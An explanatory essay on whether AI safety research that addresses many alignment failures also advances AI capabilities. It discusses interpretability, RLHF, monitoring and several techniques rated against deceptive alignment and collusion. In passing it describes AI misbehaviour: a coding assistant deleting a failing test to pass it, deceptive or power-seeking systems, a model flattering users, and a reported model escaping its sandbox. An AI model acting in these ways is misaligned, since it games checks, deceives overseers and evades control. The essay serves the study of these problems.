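# Does research that helps with every alignment failure also make AI more capable?

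## What the argument says and the terms it uses

AI safety research is work on keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Much of it concerns systems that do things their makers did not want, and researchers have described many ways this could happen. Some researchers study one of these ways at a time. Others prefer work that they expect to help with nearly all of them, such as finding out how a model (the program produced by training on large amounts of data) arrives at its answers. Advocates usually cite this generality as a reason to fund the work. Sceptics see it as a reason for concern, because research general enough to help against every failure is probably also general enough to help companies build and sell more powerful systems.

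An alignment failure is a way in which an AI system comes to act against what its developers or users intend. A minor example is a coding assistant that deletes a failing test when a programmer asks it to make the test pass. Capabilities are what a system can do across many tasks, whatever aims it serves. For example, a model that writes fluent German can write a letter of condolence or a fraudulent invoice.

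Breadth is the share of distinct alignment failures that a line of research would help with. Spillover is the gain that safety research causes in AI capabilities, or in the speed of building and deploying capable systems. Many writers call it a "capabilities externality". For example, better brakes make a lorry safer, but they also let its owner run it faster and with heavier loads. Something is dual-use if people can use it both to reduce a risk and to increase it.

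### Differential technological development

The worry about spillover comes from an older idea about the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that nobody can reliably ban a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that means speeding up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and slowing work on biological weapons. Bostrom considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be neutral, unless they come from a country one considers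 responsible.

Applied to AI, the idea becomes differential progress, meaning progress that improves safety more than capabilities. Safety research qualifies when its safety gain is larger than any spillover into capabilities, regardless of what the researchers intended.

Bostrom's original statement already recommended special support for some technologies because they would reduce a broad range of threats. The first example was superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, which the same paper also counted among the great hazards. Bostrom wrote that superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period before defences against nanotechnology were ready, and that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later anyway.

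Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that many people would still put superintelligence on the beneficial side. If it helped attackers more than defenders, he points out, it would simply make matters worse. He wonders whether opinion just follows whatever the public happens to fear, which was nanotechnology in 2002 and is AI now. His wider complaint is that the category may not be well defined, and he gives five cases in which informed people disagree:

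- A nuclear force able to strike back after an attack deters war, and it also allows one country to devastate another.
- A missile shield protects a country but may make it readier to strike first.
- Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep pace with AI, or give companies and governments a hold over their minds.
- Vaccines protect, yet a state could withhold them from an enemy as part of a biological attack.
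- Geoengineering looks to some like protection against climate change. Bostrom later named forms of it as something not to develop.

Nielsen reports that some people he has talked to find it obvious that a brain-computer interface is defensive, while others find it obvious that it is not. He accepts that it is easy to classify things like flame-retardant building materials as defensive or not. It is harder to classify new technologies by their long-run effects, which is what the term was coined for. He recommends that independent people from different backgrounds repeat the assessment regularly. Of his five cases, the missile shield is the closest to safety research. The shield can work exactly as its designers planned and still lead to harm, because its owner feels free to do harmful things while protected by it.

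### What a claim of breadth looks like

In *Marius' alignment agenda*, Marius Hobbhahn argues directly for breadth. He proposes a "science of deep learning", where deep learning means training large neural networks on data. A researcher would pick a puzzling phenomenon, such as larger language models learning to add two-digit numbers when smaller ones cannot. The researcher would then establish when it appears, examine the parts of the network involved, form a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, and try hard to refute it. One sign of success would be the ability to use a network's size, data and computing power to predict, before training, whether it will learn a given property.

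The failures Hobbhahn wants to cover include AI systems that seek power or take over, systems that cause a catastrophe by getting a crucial fact wrong, and well-meaning systems that give in to extortion because others can infer their goals. He worries most about deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. He also lists failures that nobody has foreseen. Broad research is appealing largely because nobody can design a specific remedy for a problem that nobody has thought of. A better understanding of AI systems and how training produces them would make all or most of the failures on his list easier to solve. In his words, "understanding the system better nearly always helps to align it", and this holds more or less whatever the system is.

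Hobbhahn himself raises the objection that whenever people understand a technology better, they can use the knowledge to make it more efficient or more powerful. He replies that alignment seems to need understanding more than capabilities do, that there is no obvious way around understanding systems that companies deploy at large scale, and that researchers can keep results private. The objection is stronger for one of his own examples, where the safety gain is also a capabilities gain. He ranks getting a crucial fact wrong as the least worrying failure because more capable models have more factual knowledge and may stop making this mistake. He has since moved to a more specific agenda and warns readers not to assume that he stands behind every claim in this one.

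The other standard text, Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), collects 19 arguments for why interpretability would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Developers could use it to audit a model before release, look for signs of deception, notice trouble during training and intervene, or better predict how future systems will behave. Rival developers could build trust by inspecting one another's models, and regulators could write rules that can be enforced through audits. One entry is the half-joking suggestion that the field may not need such an argument at all, given how hard it is to imagine a world in which understanding a black box does not help. After others had criticised the list at length, Nanda still thought its main point basically stood, which was that interpretability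 can help in many ways.

Those 19 entries are uses, and several may address the same failure, as auditing a finished model, checking it partway through training and searching it for deception might. The length of the list therefore somewhat overstates the breadth of the field. A small discussion group scored the entries and rated interpretability as a force multiplier highest, though Nanda says not to take the scores seriously. Under this entry, people make faster progress on alignment because they can see why a model gives a misaligned answer. It also has the most obvious second use, because a developer could use the same tool to find out why a model makes arithmetic mistakes.

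Newer agendas make similar claims. In *Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute says that studying how models learn helps with several distinct failures, including those caused by unfamiliar inputs, hostile prompts, badly specified rewards and lapses in human oversight. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes the narrower claim that anyone who hopes to align models by choosing their training data needs a deep understanding of how data shapes them. Its reason is that training can favour a simple, less accurate solution over an accurate but complicated one, so data meant to convey human values may instead produce something simplistic and dangerous. That makes such understanding necessary for one approach to alignment, but not necessarily useful against every failure.

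### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument from breadth to spillover runs as follows.

1. This research helps with every alignment failure.
2. Only general understanding of models, or general control over them, could help with every alignment failure.
3. General understanding and general control also help people build and deploy capable systems.
4. So the breadth of the research is evidence of spillover.

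Few advocates assert the first premise without qualification. Hobbhahn writes "nearly always" and "all or most". The argument still works with these qualifications, but its conclusion is somewhat weaker.

The second premise is easier to dispute, because "control" can mean two things and the argument has to use the same meaning throughout. A company can limit the damage from a great many failures, without understanding the model at all, by running it on an isolated machine with no access to money or the internet. If isolation counts as control, the third premise looks doubtful, since isolating a system does little to improve it. If control means only the power to steer what a model does, the third premise looks strong, but the second is false because isolation is then a broad measure that involves neither understanding nor control.

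The third premise has considerable support in the case of understanding, some of it from people who favour the research. A talk titled *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, on a mathematical theory that relates training data to structures inside a model, raised the possibility of controlling both the capabilities and the values of AI precisely, much as materials scientists design substances to order. In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo (2024) argues from the history of science. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that apply to everything on Earth, and Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led to principles that govern all life. Ngo argues that big advances in understanding neural networks should likewise be useful in many ways. One reader who commented on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* warned that if the whole field understood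 its models better, it would run better experiments and remove bottlenecks on performance.

Deployment is a separate channel that doesn't require any model to become more capable. Andrew Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, observes that companies use any improvement in making AI do what people want almost immediately, both in products that customers like better and in tools that speed up their own developers.

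Not all understanding helps alignment and capabilities equally, though. Ngo expects research on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network during training, to lead mostly to better optimisers, and has more hope that studying what happens inside the finished model will help alignment. A broad definition of capabilities can also make the third premise look stronger than it is. One contributor to the online discussion *Alignment and capabilities* notes that if capabilities meant anything that makes an AI more useful to a person or company, alignment research would be capabilities research by definition, though a very small part of it compared with faster chips and better network designs. The premise is more than a matter of definition only if a safety advance could in principle change neither what models can do nor how quickly they are deployed.

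Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion is only that broad safety research is more likely than narrow safety research to have substantial spillover. In an invented example, 60% of projects with substantial spillover are broad, compared with 30% of projects without it. Learning that a project is broad then doubles the odds that it has substantial spillover. Someone who had put the chance at 50% should move to about 67%, and someone who had put it at 25% should move to 40%. Neither person learns how large the spillover would be. Breadth is also indirect evidence. It is most useful before a project has produced anything, and it adds little once people can see what a method does and who has adopted it.

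### Three questions that run together

The claim that a piece of safety research "advances capabilities" can answer three questions. The easiest is whether there is any spillover at all, and Hobbhahn, for one, readily grants that there can be some.

The size of a capability gain depends partly on its kind. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* separates improvements within the current way of building models, such as better-tuned training settings, from discovering a new way to build them. Its author guesses that most interpretability work is too slow to help much with everyday tuning, but is less sure that it could never lead to a new approach. One such discovery could outweigh many small improvements, so an average over past projects may be a poor guide to the risk. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* objects to sorting techniques into safe and unsafe, because the capability gain also has to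 be weighed against the safety gain.

Whether the work is worth doing is a separate question. Critch thinks safety advances almost always bring powerful AI closer, but denies that this settles whether they harm humanity. Earlier arrival might even be safer if the alternative is a late breakthrough when a huge stock of computing power is already available. Conversely, a safety technique with no effect on timing could still do harm if misused. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* compares research to a game in which each technology unlocks others, so the value of a result depends partly on what else people are developing.

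People who have thought about the argument tend to give one of three answers. Some say that alignment and capabilities research overlap deeply, because whatever lets people direct an AI also lets them make it more capable. Nate Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, considers the two kinds of progress "likely intertwined".

Others say researchers can avoid most of the overlap by choosing their problems well. Ngo suggests studying rare, worst-case misbehaviour, arguing that this work generally looks quite different from work to raise average performance.

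A third group says that the overlap is real and acceptable. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defends his early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. He rejects the charge that this work did more harm than good, but also denies that such research is automatically beneficial.

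## The case that broad safety research also advances capabilities

### What researchers find inside a model

Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the most detailed argument that understanding a model also strengthens it. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he predicts that researchers who learn to read the inner workings of large language models will find a mess, like software that seems to run smoothly but whose code is full of makeshift fixes built up over decades. He expects the mess to extend to the model's aims, so that a system that does what people ask may have nothing inside it that resembles caring about the request.

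People would have to untangle such a system to aim it properly, and Soares thinks that untangling it would also make it more capable. A tangled system is presumably inefficient, error-prone and sometimes self-defeating. Once untangled, it would reach accurate conclusions more reliably and notice opportunities faster. He guesses that the first big capability gains would come before the first big alignment gains, because waste is easier to spot than a wrong aim. Interpretability researchers would then learn that a network is badly designed before they learned that it is pursuing the wrong ends. Somebody could use those early insights to build a stronger system while the alignment work was still unfinished.

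This order of events supports his conclusion more than the overlap itself does. A careful developer could apply both gains if they arrived together, but if capability comes first, there is a period when everyone can build stronger systems before anyone can direct them toward intended goals. Publishing also becomes riskier as the field improves. Early interpretability results can do little harm in public while they are far from improving any model, and openness helps a young field grow. But if Soares is right about the order, researchers would find serious capability gains before they knew enough to make AI safe. He allows an exception for an AI that is already correcting its own flaws. Such a system might have little inefficiency left to find while its aims were still visibly wrong, but he thinks it would be too late by then.

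*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), by a Stanford researcher who is enthusiastic about interpretability, describes a record that fits this order. Potts answers the charge that the field has never improved a model with examples such as "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Their discovery led to better versions of a rival type of network. He is much less positive about safety, where he says interpretability has not really come close to its goal. His test case is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced it by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found the cause by examining the model's internals.

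Potts's list of successes is generous, because he was writing to persuade sceptics that interpretability is useful and he counts much informal analysis as part of the field. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, offers a more mundane explanation for the same pattern. He argues that insights into a model are easier to use for efficiency than for oversight because developers can measure efficiency well but have no clear measure of safety. His example is the logit lens, a way of reading a provisional answer from a model's middle layers. He knew of no system for catching deception that was built on it, but a very similar method had already made models run faster. If Segerie is right that capability gains come first because of poor measurement, better measures of safety could change the order, whereas the cause Soares proposes is harder to address.

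It is also unclear how much of the mess inside a network is waste. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* reports that researchers at Anthropic, the AI company he runs, found that most single neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated words and concepts. He attributes this to the network mixing concepts together, which lets it represent more concepts than it has neurons and so learn more. Researchers still disagree about how much networks do this. To the extent that they do, the mixing is a form of compression, and a tidier network of the same size might hold less information.

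Soares weakens his case by conceding that he expects the fastest way to build more powerful systems to remain one that sheds little light on how they work, which in practice means larger networks and more data. Developers would then get most of their gains without interpretability. Potts responds with the example of how language models represent word order. Early models gave each position its own fixed code. Researchers studied what models did with these codes, found the codes' limits, and designed replacements that helped make today's very long inputs possible. Enlarging the old models would not have been enough. When understanding removes an obstacle to scaling, the finding becomes more valuable as companies add computing power. Trial and error also costs more as models grow, which gives developers another reason to look for insight before they spend.

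One commenter on Soares's essay accepts that capability comes first but is less troubled by it, arguing that capability gains made the control problem solvable for the Wright brothers. According to the commenter, the brothers worked for a long time to build a better glider, found that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong, and collected their own data. Once they had a capable glider, they solved control quickly. This differs from the story people sometimes tell, in which the brothers solved steering before they added power, while their rivals fitted engines and crashed. Soares, however, is worried about a first failure from which nobody recovers, whereas a failed glider endangered only its pilot.

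### A model that does as it is told

Control improves capability more directly, because a model that reliably follows instructions is a better product. In a 2023 interview (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*), Altman said that training on human feedback makes a model much easier to use and that users more often get what they want at the first attempt. He thought this mattered a lot "even if the base capability was there before", and said the training needs far less data than building the underlying model does.

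This training may not change the model's underlying skills, but it lets people use more of them, which leads companies to deploy the system faster. Inventing facts, ignoring instructions and cheating on its tests each make a coding assistant less valuable to buyers, so a technique that fixed all three problems would be worth more commercially than one that fixed only one.

That reasoning applies only to failures that customers notice. A system that behaved perfectly for years while waiting for a chance to act against its developers would serve customers well until then, so no customer would pay extra to have the flaw removed. Ngo advises studying rare, worst-case behaviour partly for this reason.

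Amodei advocates interpretability as a safety technique, and he openly presents its commercial use as a further reason to develop it. He writes that companies keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could be very harmful. In some cases the law is the obstacle. Lenders, for example, must be able to explain mortgage decisions, and they cannot explain the output of a model that nobody understands. Amodei says Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations, and he tells competitors who dislike this to invest in interpretability themselves.

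Poor control of models can also hold up a company's research, as it did at OpenAI in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused the training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework. OpenAI's response included more secure research environments, wider monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and more alignment research. The next month, it decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the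 Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

When a company holds back a model because it falls short of the company's safety standard, any research that gets the model to meet that standard brings the release forward. The research can save at most the time the company would otherwise have waited, so it saves none at a company with no safety standard. The earlier release is worse if the research only helped the model pass the company's tests than if it made the model safer.

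### Skills that every research assistant needs

Some researchers hope to hand alignment research over to AI systems. In principle this is the broadest safety measure, because a competent automated researcher could work on any failure, including ones nobody has noticed yet. AI systems do best where a computer or an experiment can check their answers, but much of alignment research offers no such check. No test can settle whether a proposed definition of honesty captures what people care about, or whether an argument about the motives of future systems is sound. Anyone who wants to automate the work therefore has reason to improve AI systems' judgement on questions without a known answer.

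Ordinary AI research suffers from the same weakness. A researcher who wants a more powerful model must decide which of a hundred ideas is worth an expensive experiment, and must interpret messy results that support several explanations. Better judgement helps with both tasks. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. He finds it plausible that catastrophe is more likely to come through AI "slop", work that looks good but isn't, than through AI systems that scheme against people. If so, he suggests, the interests of alignment and capabilities research converge, because both benefit when AI produces less slop.

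Skills in language models tend to spread, so it may be hard to improve only the judgement that alignment needs, for example by training models on philosophy. Training on logic puzzles has raised scores on unrelated mathematics tests. Asking a model to think step by step, a small change to the prompt, improved answers in many subjects and helped to inspire the training methods behind today's reasoning models. A method that gets a model to reason well about philosophy might also get it to reason well about how to build a better model. The case would be weaker if there were an example of developers improving a skill like philosophical reasoning with a method that worked for nothing else.

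Easing a bottleneck that both kinds of research share need not help them equally. Suppose that judgement on open questions takes up 60% of the time in alignment research and 20% in capabilities research, and that a new method doubles the speed of that part. Alignment projects would then take 70% of their former time and capabilities projects 90%, which makes alignment research about 43% faster and capabilities research about 11% faster. These figures are invented, but alignment research would plausibly gain more, since it probably does need more conceptual work. Even an 11% speedup in capabilities research would leave less time for people who are drafting laws, raising money for a new technique or building ways to verify how companies use their computing power, and better AI judgement may do little to speed up their work.

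Defenders of such projects sometimes reply that the big laboratories spend so much on capabilities that a small outside group is unlikely to add anything. That reply is hard to reconcile with their claims that the laboratories are neglecting this kind of judgement and that a small group could make real progress on it. If those claims are true and the same judgement limits capabilities research, the laboratories have missed an easy gain and the project would give it to them. To keep the reply, a defender has to give up either the claim that progress is easy or the claim that safety and capabilities research need the same judgement.

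An automated researcher is useful for alignment only if people can trust its work. A model that flatters its users or hides its mistakes would produce alignment research that looked convincing but was wrong. Capabilities research is less exposed to this problem because people can measure whether a new training method raises a model's scores. Soares similarly expects AI systems to be able to help with capabilities long before they can help with alignment.

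### Discoveries with unplanned uses

Ngo argues from physics and biology that great discoveries are useful far outside the fields where they began. This argument is about science in general, so it does not depend on models being messy or on customers paying for obedience. Important research often connects fields that seemed separate, and those connections become clear only as the work proceeds, so people cannot reliably sort research by its effects in advance.

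He backs this up with safety methods that have, or may acquire, a second use. Scalable oversight, which means supervising AI work that people cannot easily check themselves, can catch misbehaviour and also clean up training data. AI models used as critics have already found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human reviewers had rated flawless. Interpretability tools let people inspect a model and also adjust its internal activity to improve its performance. Methods for getting a model to reveal what it knows might one day extract what AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has learned about proteins. MIRI kept its theoretical work on idealised reasoners secret because it thought the results might advance capabilities.

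The examples from MIRI and AlphaFold show only that informed people expected a second use, not that one emerged. The historical cases are biased toward success, because people remember the laws of motion and the theory of evolution, which spread, and have forgotten many careful studies of stars and barnacles that did not. A fairer test would take a sample of research from one period and count how much of it found uses elsewhere. Ngo's argument is also about how big a discovery is, not how many failures it would help prevent. It gives little reason to expect spillover from a modest technique, even one that could apply to many failures.

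### What a claim of breadth is worth as evidence

A project's breadth is separate evidence from its authors' claim that it is broad. People who choose between research proposals usually have only the claim.

The invented rates of 60% and 30% can also be applied to claims. Of 100 proposals, 20 would have a large spillover. In 60% of those 20 and 30% of the other 80, researchers claim that the work would help with every alignment failure. That makes 12 claims from high-spillover projects and 24 from the rest, so hearing the claim raises the estimated chance of a large spillover from 20% to 33%.

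Now suppose that 60% of the proposals in each group include the claim. Then 12 high-spillover proposals and 48 others include it, and 12 out of 60 is 20%, the same as the original estimate. In that case, the claim is no evidence of spillover. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often high-spillover proposals include the claim than the others do, not on the original 60% itself.

The two rates may be close. A promise to help with everything is easy to make and appeals to funders, so it may show only that the plan is vague. Segerie complains that interpretability pursues too many goals at once, and that its supporters list possible benefits without explaining why these outweigh the possible harms. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* observes that most of the ways such research might advance alignment have not happened yet, so people can reach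 any conclusion they like about its net effect and will tend to favour their own work.

A stated mechanism is much better evidence of spillover. Suppose that 40% of the high-spillover proposals describe a tool that developers could obviously use to improve their products, and that only 5% of the others do. Then 8 high-spillover proposals and 4 others describe such a tool, so the estimated chance that a proposal has high spillover rises from 20% to 67% if it describes one. Amodei's essay is a real example of a broad claim with a stated mechanism. He hopes for a "brain scan" of a finished model that would find tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that let users get around its restrictions, and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers could obviously use that last set of findings to make their models more capable.

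### How broad the leading techniques are

The first premise of the argument is that some research really does help with every failure. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, offer a partial test. They took seven well-known alignment techniques and asked whether each would still work under seven difficult conditions. One condition is that developers are unwilling to pay a high "safety tax", the loss of performance or other cost that comes with making a system safe. The other six are:

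- very large or sudden jumps in capability;
- deceptive alignment that appears early in training;
- collusion between AI systems;
- emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas;
- tasks on which judging an answer is not much easier than producing one;
- models that carry the lessons of alignment training into new situations in dangerous ways.

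The table gives their ratings, with the safety tax set apart from the other six conditions.

| Technique | How it works | Safety tax an obstacle? | Other conditions withstood, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate outputs, and training favours the ones they like | No | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI system rates outputs against written principles | No | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | No | 0 |
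| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Unclear | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | No | 4 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and answers questions without pursuing goals | Yes | 4, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and a new model learns from the combined work | Yes | 5 |

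No technique withstands every alignment failure. Iterated amplification has the best score, five, but even that is doubtful. Dung and Mai list it in their table as resistant to deception and collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. Without those two points, it would score three. RLHF scores one point, because it uses no second AI system that a model could collude with.

The pattern counts against the argument from breadth. If breadth generally brought commercial benefits, the broad techniques should be the easy ones to sell. Yet the three techniques that fit most easily into current products withstand almost none of the six conditions, and two of the three that withstand the most would probably make systems less competitive. Dung and Mai expect a Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than a conventionally trained model for the foreseeable future. Representation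 engineering is the exception, because it is cheap and withstands four of the six conditions. It works by examining and adjusting a model's internals, which is the kind of research that most worries Soares.

These ratings are a rough guide at best. Dung and Mai reached them by reasoning about the techniques, without new experiments, and call the analysis highly exploratory. Their conditions also describe when a technique might stop working, rather than how an AI might misbehave. Only deception, collusion, emergent misalignment and dangerous generalisation come close to being alignment failures. On those four, Scientist AI scores three with one unclear, so no technique clearly passes all four. The safety tax measures how much a technique burdens the system that uses it. Research on a technique with a high safety tax could still teach developers something they can use elsewhere.

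A programme of research can also be broad even when none of its parts is. Dung and Mai note that debate and representation engineering have mostly different weaknesses. On their ratings, the pair would leave only dangerous generalisation uncovered, although nobody yet knows whether the two work well together. A programme that funded both would address most of the listed problems, but its breadth would be poor evidence of spillover into capabilities, because it would come from combining techniques and would not require any deep general insight.

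### Many failures without many tasks

The second premise is that only general understanding or general control could help with every failure. A technique can be general across failures or across the tasks a system performs, and the two are easy to confuse. A technique can have the first kind of generality without the second, just as a smoke alarm detects fires from many causes but doesn't help with cooking.

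In monitoring, a second program reads a model's written reasoning and alerts a person when something looks wrong. As long as the reasoning is readable and honest, the monitor might catch deception, sabotage and cheating on tests without making the model better at subjects like chemistry. The effect on capabilities would come through deployment, since a company with a good monitor may feel able to release its model sooner.

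The spillover from a tool like this probably depends on how much detail it provides. A developer trying to build a stronger model gets little help from an alarm that only signals a fault, and much more from a tool that traces the fault to a particular step in the computation. Amodei describes how researchers followed a model as it worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas, from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". A developer could use the same method to find the step where a model goes wrong on a harder question and try to repair it. Safety researchers want that detail too, because an alarm alone does not show them how to fix the fault.

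Some training data might also help with many alignment failures without making a model more capable. Hoogland (2025) argues in *SLT for AI Safety* that, of the basic inputs to deep learning (the network's design, the procedure that adjusts it, and the data), data is the main one that distinguishes alignment from capabilities. A dataset that taught a model to admit its mistakes in thousands of different settings, for instance, might help against several failures without teaching it any new science. But to choose that data well, researchers would need to know how data shapes what a model learns, and a company could use the same knowledge to choose data that teaches a model chemistry.

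## The case that safety can be improved without capabilities

Some researchers accept that work on understanding and controlling AI in general can also make it more capable, but think that safety researchers can avoid most of this spillover by choosing other problems. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) starts from an old distinction in ethics between intellectual and moral virtues. A person can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest, just or kind. If AI systems are similar, good behaviour does not come automatically with intelligence, and researchers can work on it separately.

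They use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. Hendrycks also includes planning, efficiency, helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions, but leaves out specialised applications such as climate modelling. By this definition, training a model to follow instructions better is capabilities research, whatever the reason for it.

### Moving off the trend line

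A researcher can raise a model's score on a safety measure without changing anything else about the model, or by making the whole model more intelligent, which raises the safety score as a by-product. Both would look like safety progress in a paper that reported only the safety score. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that the second approach has a mixed effect on risk, because a more intelligent model avoids more accidents but can also do more damage.

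Research aimed at capabilities often improves safety as a by-product. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general dataset before it learns a particular task, makes models more accurate, which was its developers' main goal, and also improves several measures of robustness. A better understanding of the world makes a model less likely to cause harm by accident, though it also makes the model more able to cause harm deliberately.

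Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the problem with a plot of image-recognition models. The horizontal axis shows each model's accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly, on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. The vertical axis shows how well each model detects anomalies, meaning pictures unlike those it learned from, as measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen anomaly as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary picture, so guessing scores 50% and perfect detection scores 100%.

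More accurate models tend to be better at detecting anomalies, and the points cluster around a rising line. But extending the line to 100% accuracy gives an AUROC of only about 88%. On this trend, a model that never mislabelled an ordinary photograph would still rank an ordinary picture as more suspicious than an anomalous one in about 12 of every 100 pairs. To do better, researchers need methods that lift a model above the line, and the plot shows that such methods exist.

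A method can lift a model above the trend line and still have spillover. Suppose, for illustration, that every 5 points of accuracy normally bring 2 points of AUROC. A method that adds 5 points of accuracy and 2 of AUROC makes the model no safer than ordinary progress would. A method that adds 5 points of accuracy and 6 of AUROC beats the trend by 4 points, but it also makes the model more accurate. Only a method that raises AUROC and leaves accuracy unchanged avoids spillover on this measure. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to beat the trend, and suggest that more cautious researchers leave capabilities unchanged. They don't want researchers to make models less capable, and Hendrycks points out that developers would be unlikely to use a method that did.

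The plot is good evidence that anomaly detection and accuracy don't always improve together. It is weaker evidence for the 88% ceiling, which comes from extending a trend among existing models to a level none of them has reached. The plot also covers only one safety measure in one kind of model. *Safetywashing*, a later study, applied a similar test to many safety benchmarks.

They advise researchers to measure how every new method changes both its safety score and a measure of general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores. Hendrycks accepts that the balance between the two is what ultimately matters, but thinks researchers will make better decisions if they aim for no spillover into capabilities. Competition and the rewards for building powerful models give people strong motives to overestimate the safety value of work they already want to do. A rule against spillover leaves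 less room for that than letting each team weigh safety gains against capability gains.

Some researchers object that certain safety problems can be studied only in more capable systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers have plenty of useful problems to work on now and can wait for others to build those systems. Capabilities research already has many people working on it, so someone else will probably do the work anyway. This gives a safety researcher a reason to avoid it even if the spillover would be harmless.

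### Splitting a mixed goal into parts

When a safety goal overlaps with capabilities, researchers can sometimes divide it and keep the part that does not. Hendrycks and Mazeika do this with truthfulness, which they divide into three properties:

- Accuracy means having correct beliefs about the world.
- Calibration means expressing the right amount of confidence, so that answers given with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time.
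- Honesty means reporting what the model internally represents as true.

A model that faithfully reports a false belief is honest but inaccurate, and a model with accurate beliefs can still be dishonest if it knowingly gives a wrong answer to please a user. Hendrycks and Mazeika class accuracy as a capability and advise safety researchers to work on honesty and on calibration, which means expressing the right level of confidence. Hendrycks warns that a model trained to seek truth as hard as possible would be a general research assistant, which people would probably use for capabilities research.

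Honesty is harder to separate from capabilities in practice than by definition. To test whether a model reports its beliefs, a researcher needs a way to identify those beliefs without relying on the model's own statements. That requires research into the model's internals, which Soares expects to make models more capable. Hendrycks cites one early method for finding such beliefs as having no effect on general capabilities, but a more complete method might well affect them.

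Learning what people prefer is another goal that mixes safety with capabilities. RLHF does this for tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences can amount to making the model smarter. Companies already collect similar judgements to improve advertising, search and translation. Hendrycks adds that these preferences are often inconsistent and specific to a situation, so they may be a poor guide in the unfamiliar world that very capable AI would create.

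They would prefer models to learn lasting human values, such as the worth of friendship or the wrongness of breaking a promise. These values contain much less information about how to do a task well than judgements about good summaries or good code do. But some ways of teaching them could still improve general capabilities. For example, someone who wanted a model to judge actions by their consequences could try to make it better at predicting what will happen. *When is AI safety research harmful* raises a similar difficulty with learning human values from examples, which might require a very deep understanding of people.

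The same problem affects research on cooperation between AI systems. Such research could reduce dangerous conflicts, but training systems to do better in games where everyone can gain may simply make them better at planning.

### The exchange over robustness and honesty

In January 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told an interviewer that people wrongly treat alignment and capabilities as unrelated, when "they're almost the same thing". He said progress on each had helped the other. The remark, recorded in *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, led Christiano and Hendrycks to argue in the comments.

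Christiano disagreed with part of what Altman said, arguing that what matters is how safe AI systems are at a given level of capability. It would be good news if very intelligent systems understood that they should not kill people, but that would be no reason to build them sooner, because less capable systems were never going to kill anyone. The trend line is based on similar reasoning, since it also compares a model's safety with what one would expect at its level of capability.

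Hendrycks listed areas of safety research that he thought mostly had no spillover into capabilities, including anomaly detection, honesty, transparency, the detection of "trojans" (harmful behaviours that someone has hidden in a model) and adversarial robustness (the ability to withstand inputs designed to fool a model). Christiano replied that unreliability keeps companies from using AI in many applications, so anything that makes practical systems more robust also makes them more valuable. He disagreed even more strongly about honesty, saying that AI systems that confidently state falsehoods were a major obstacle to deployment at companies such as Google. He also thought that interpretability often had some spillover, especially when it revealed what a model was really doing.

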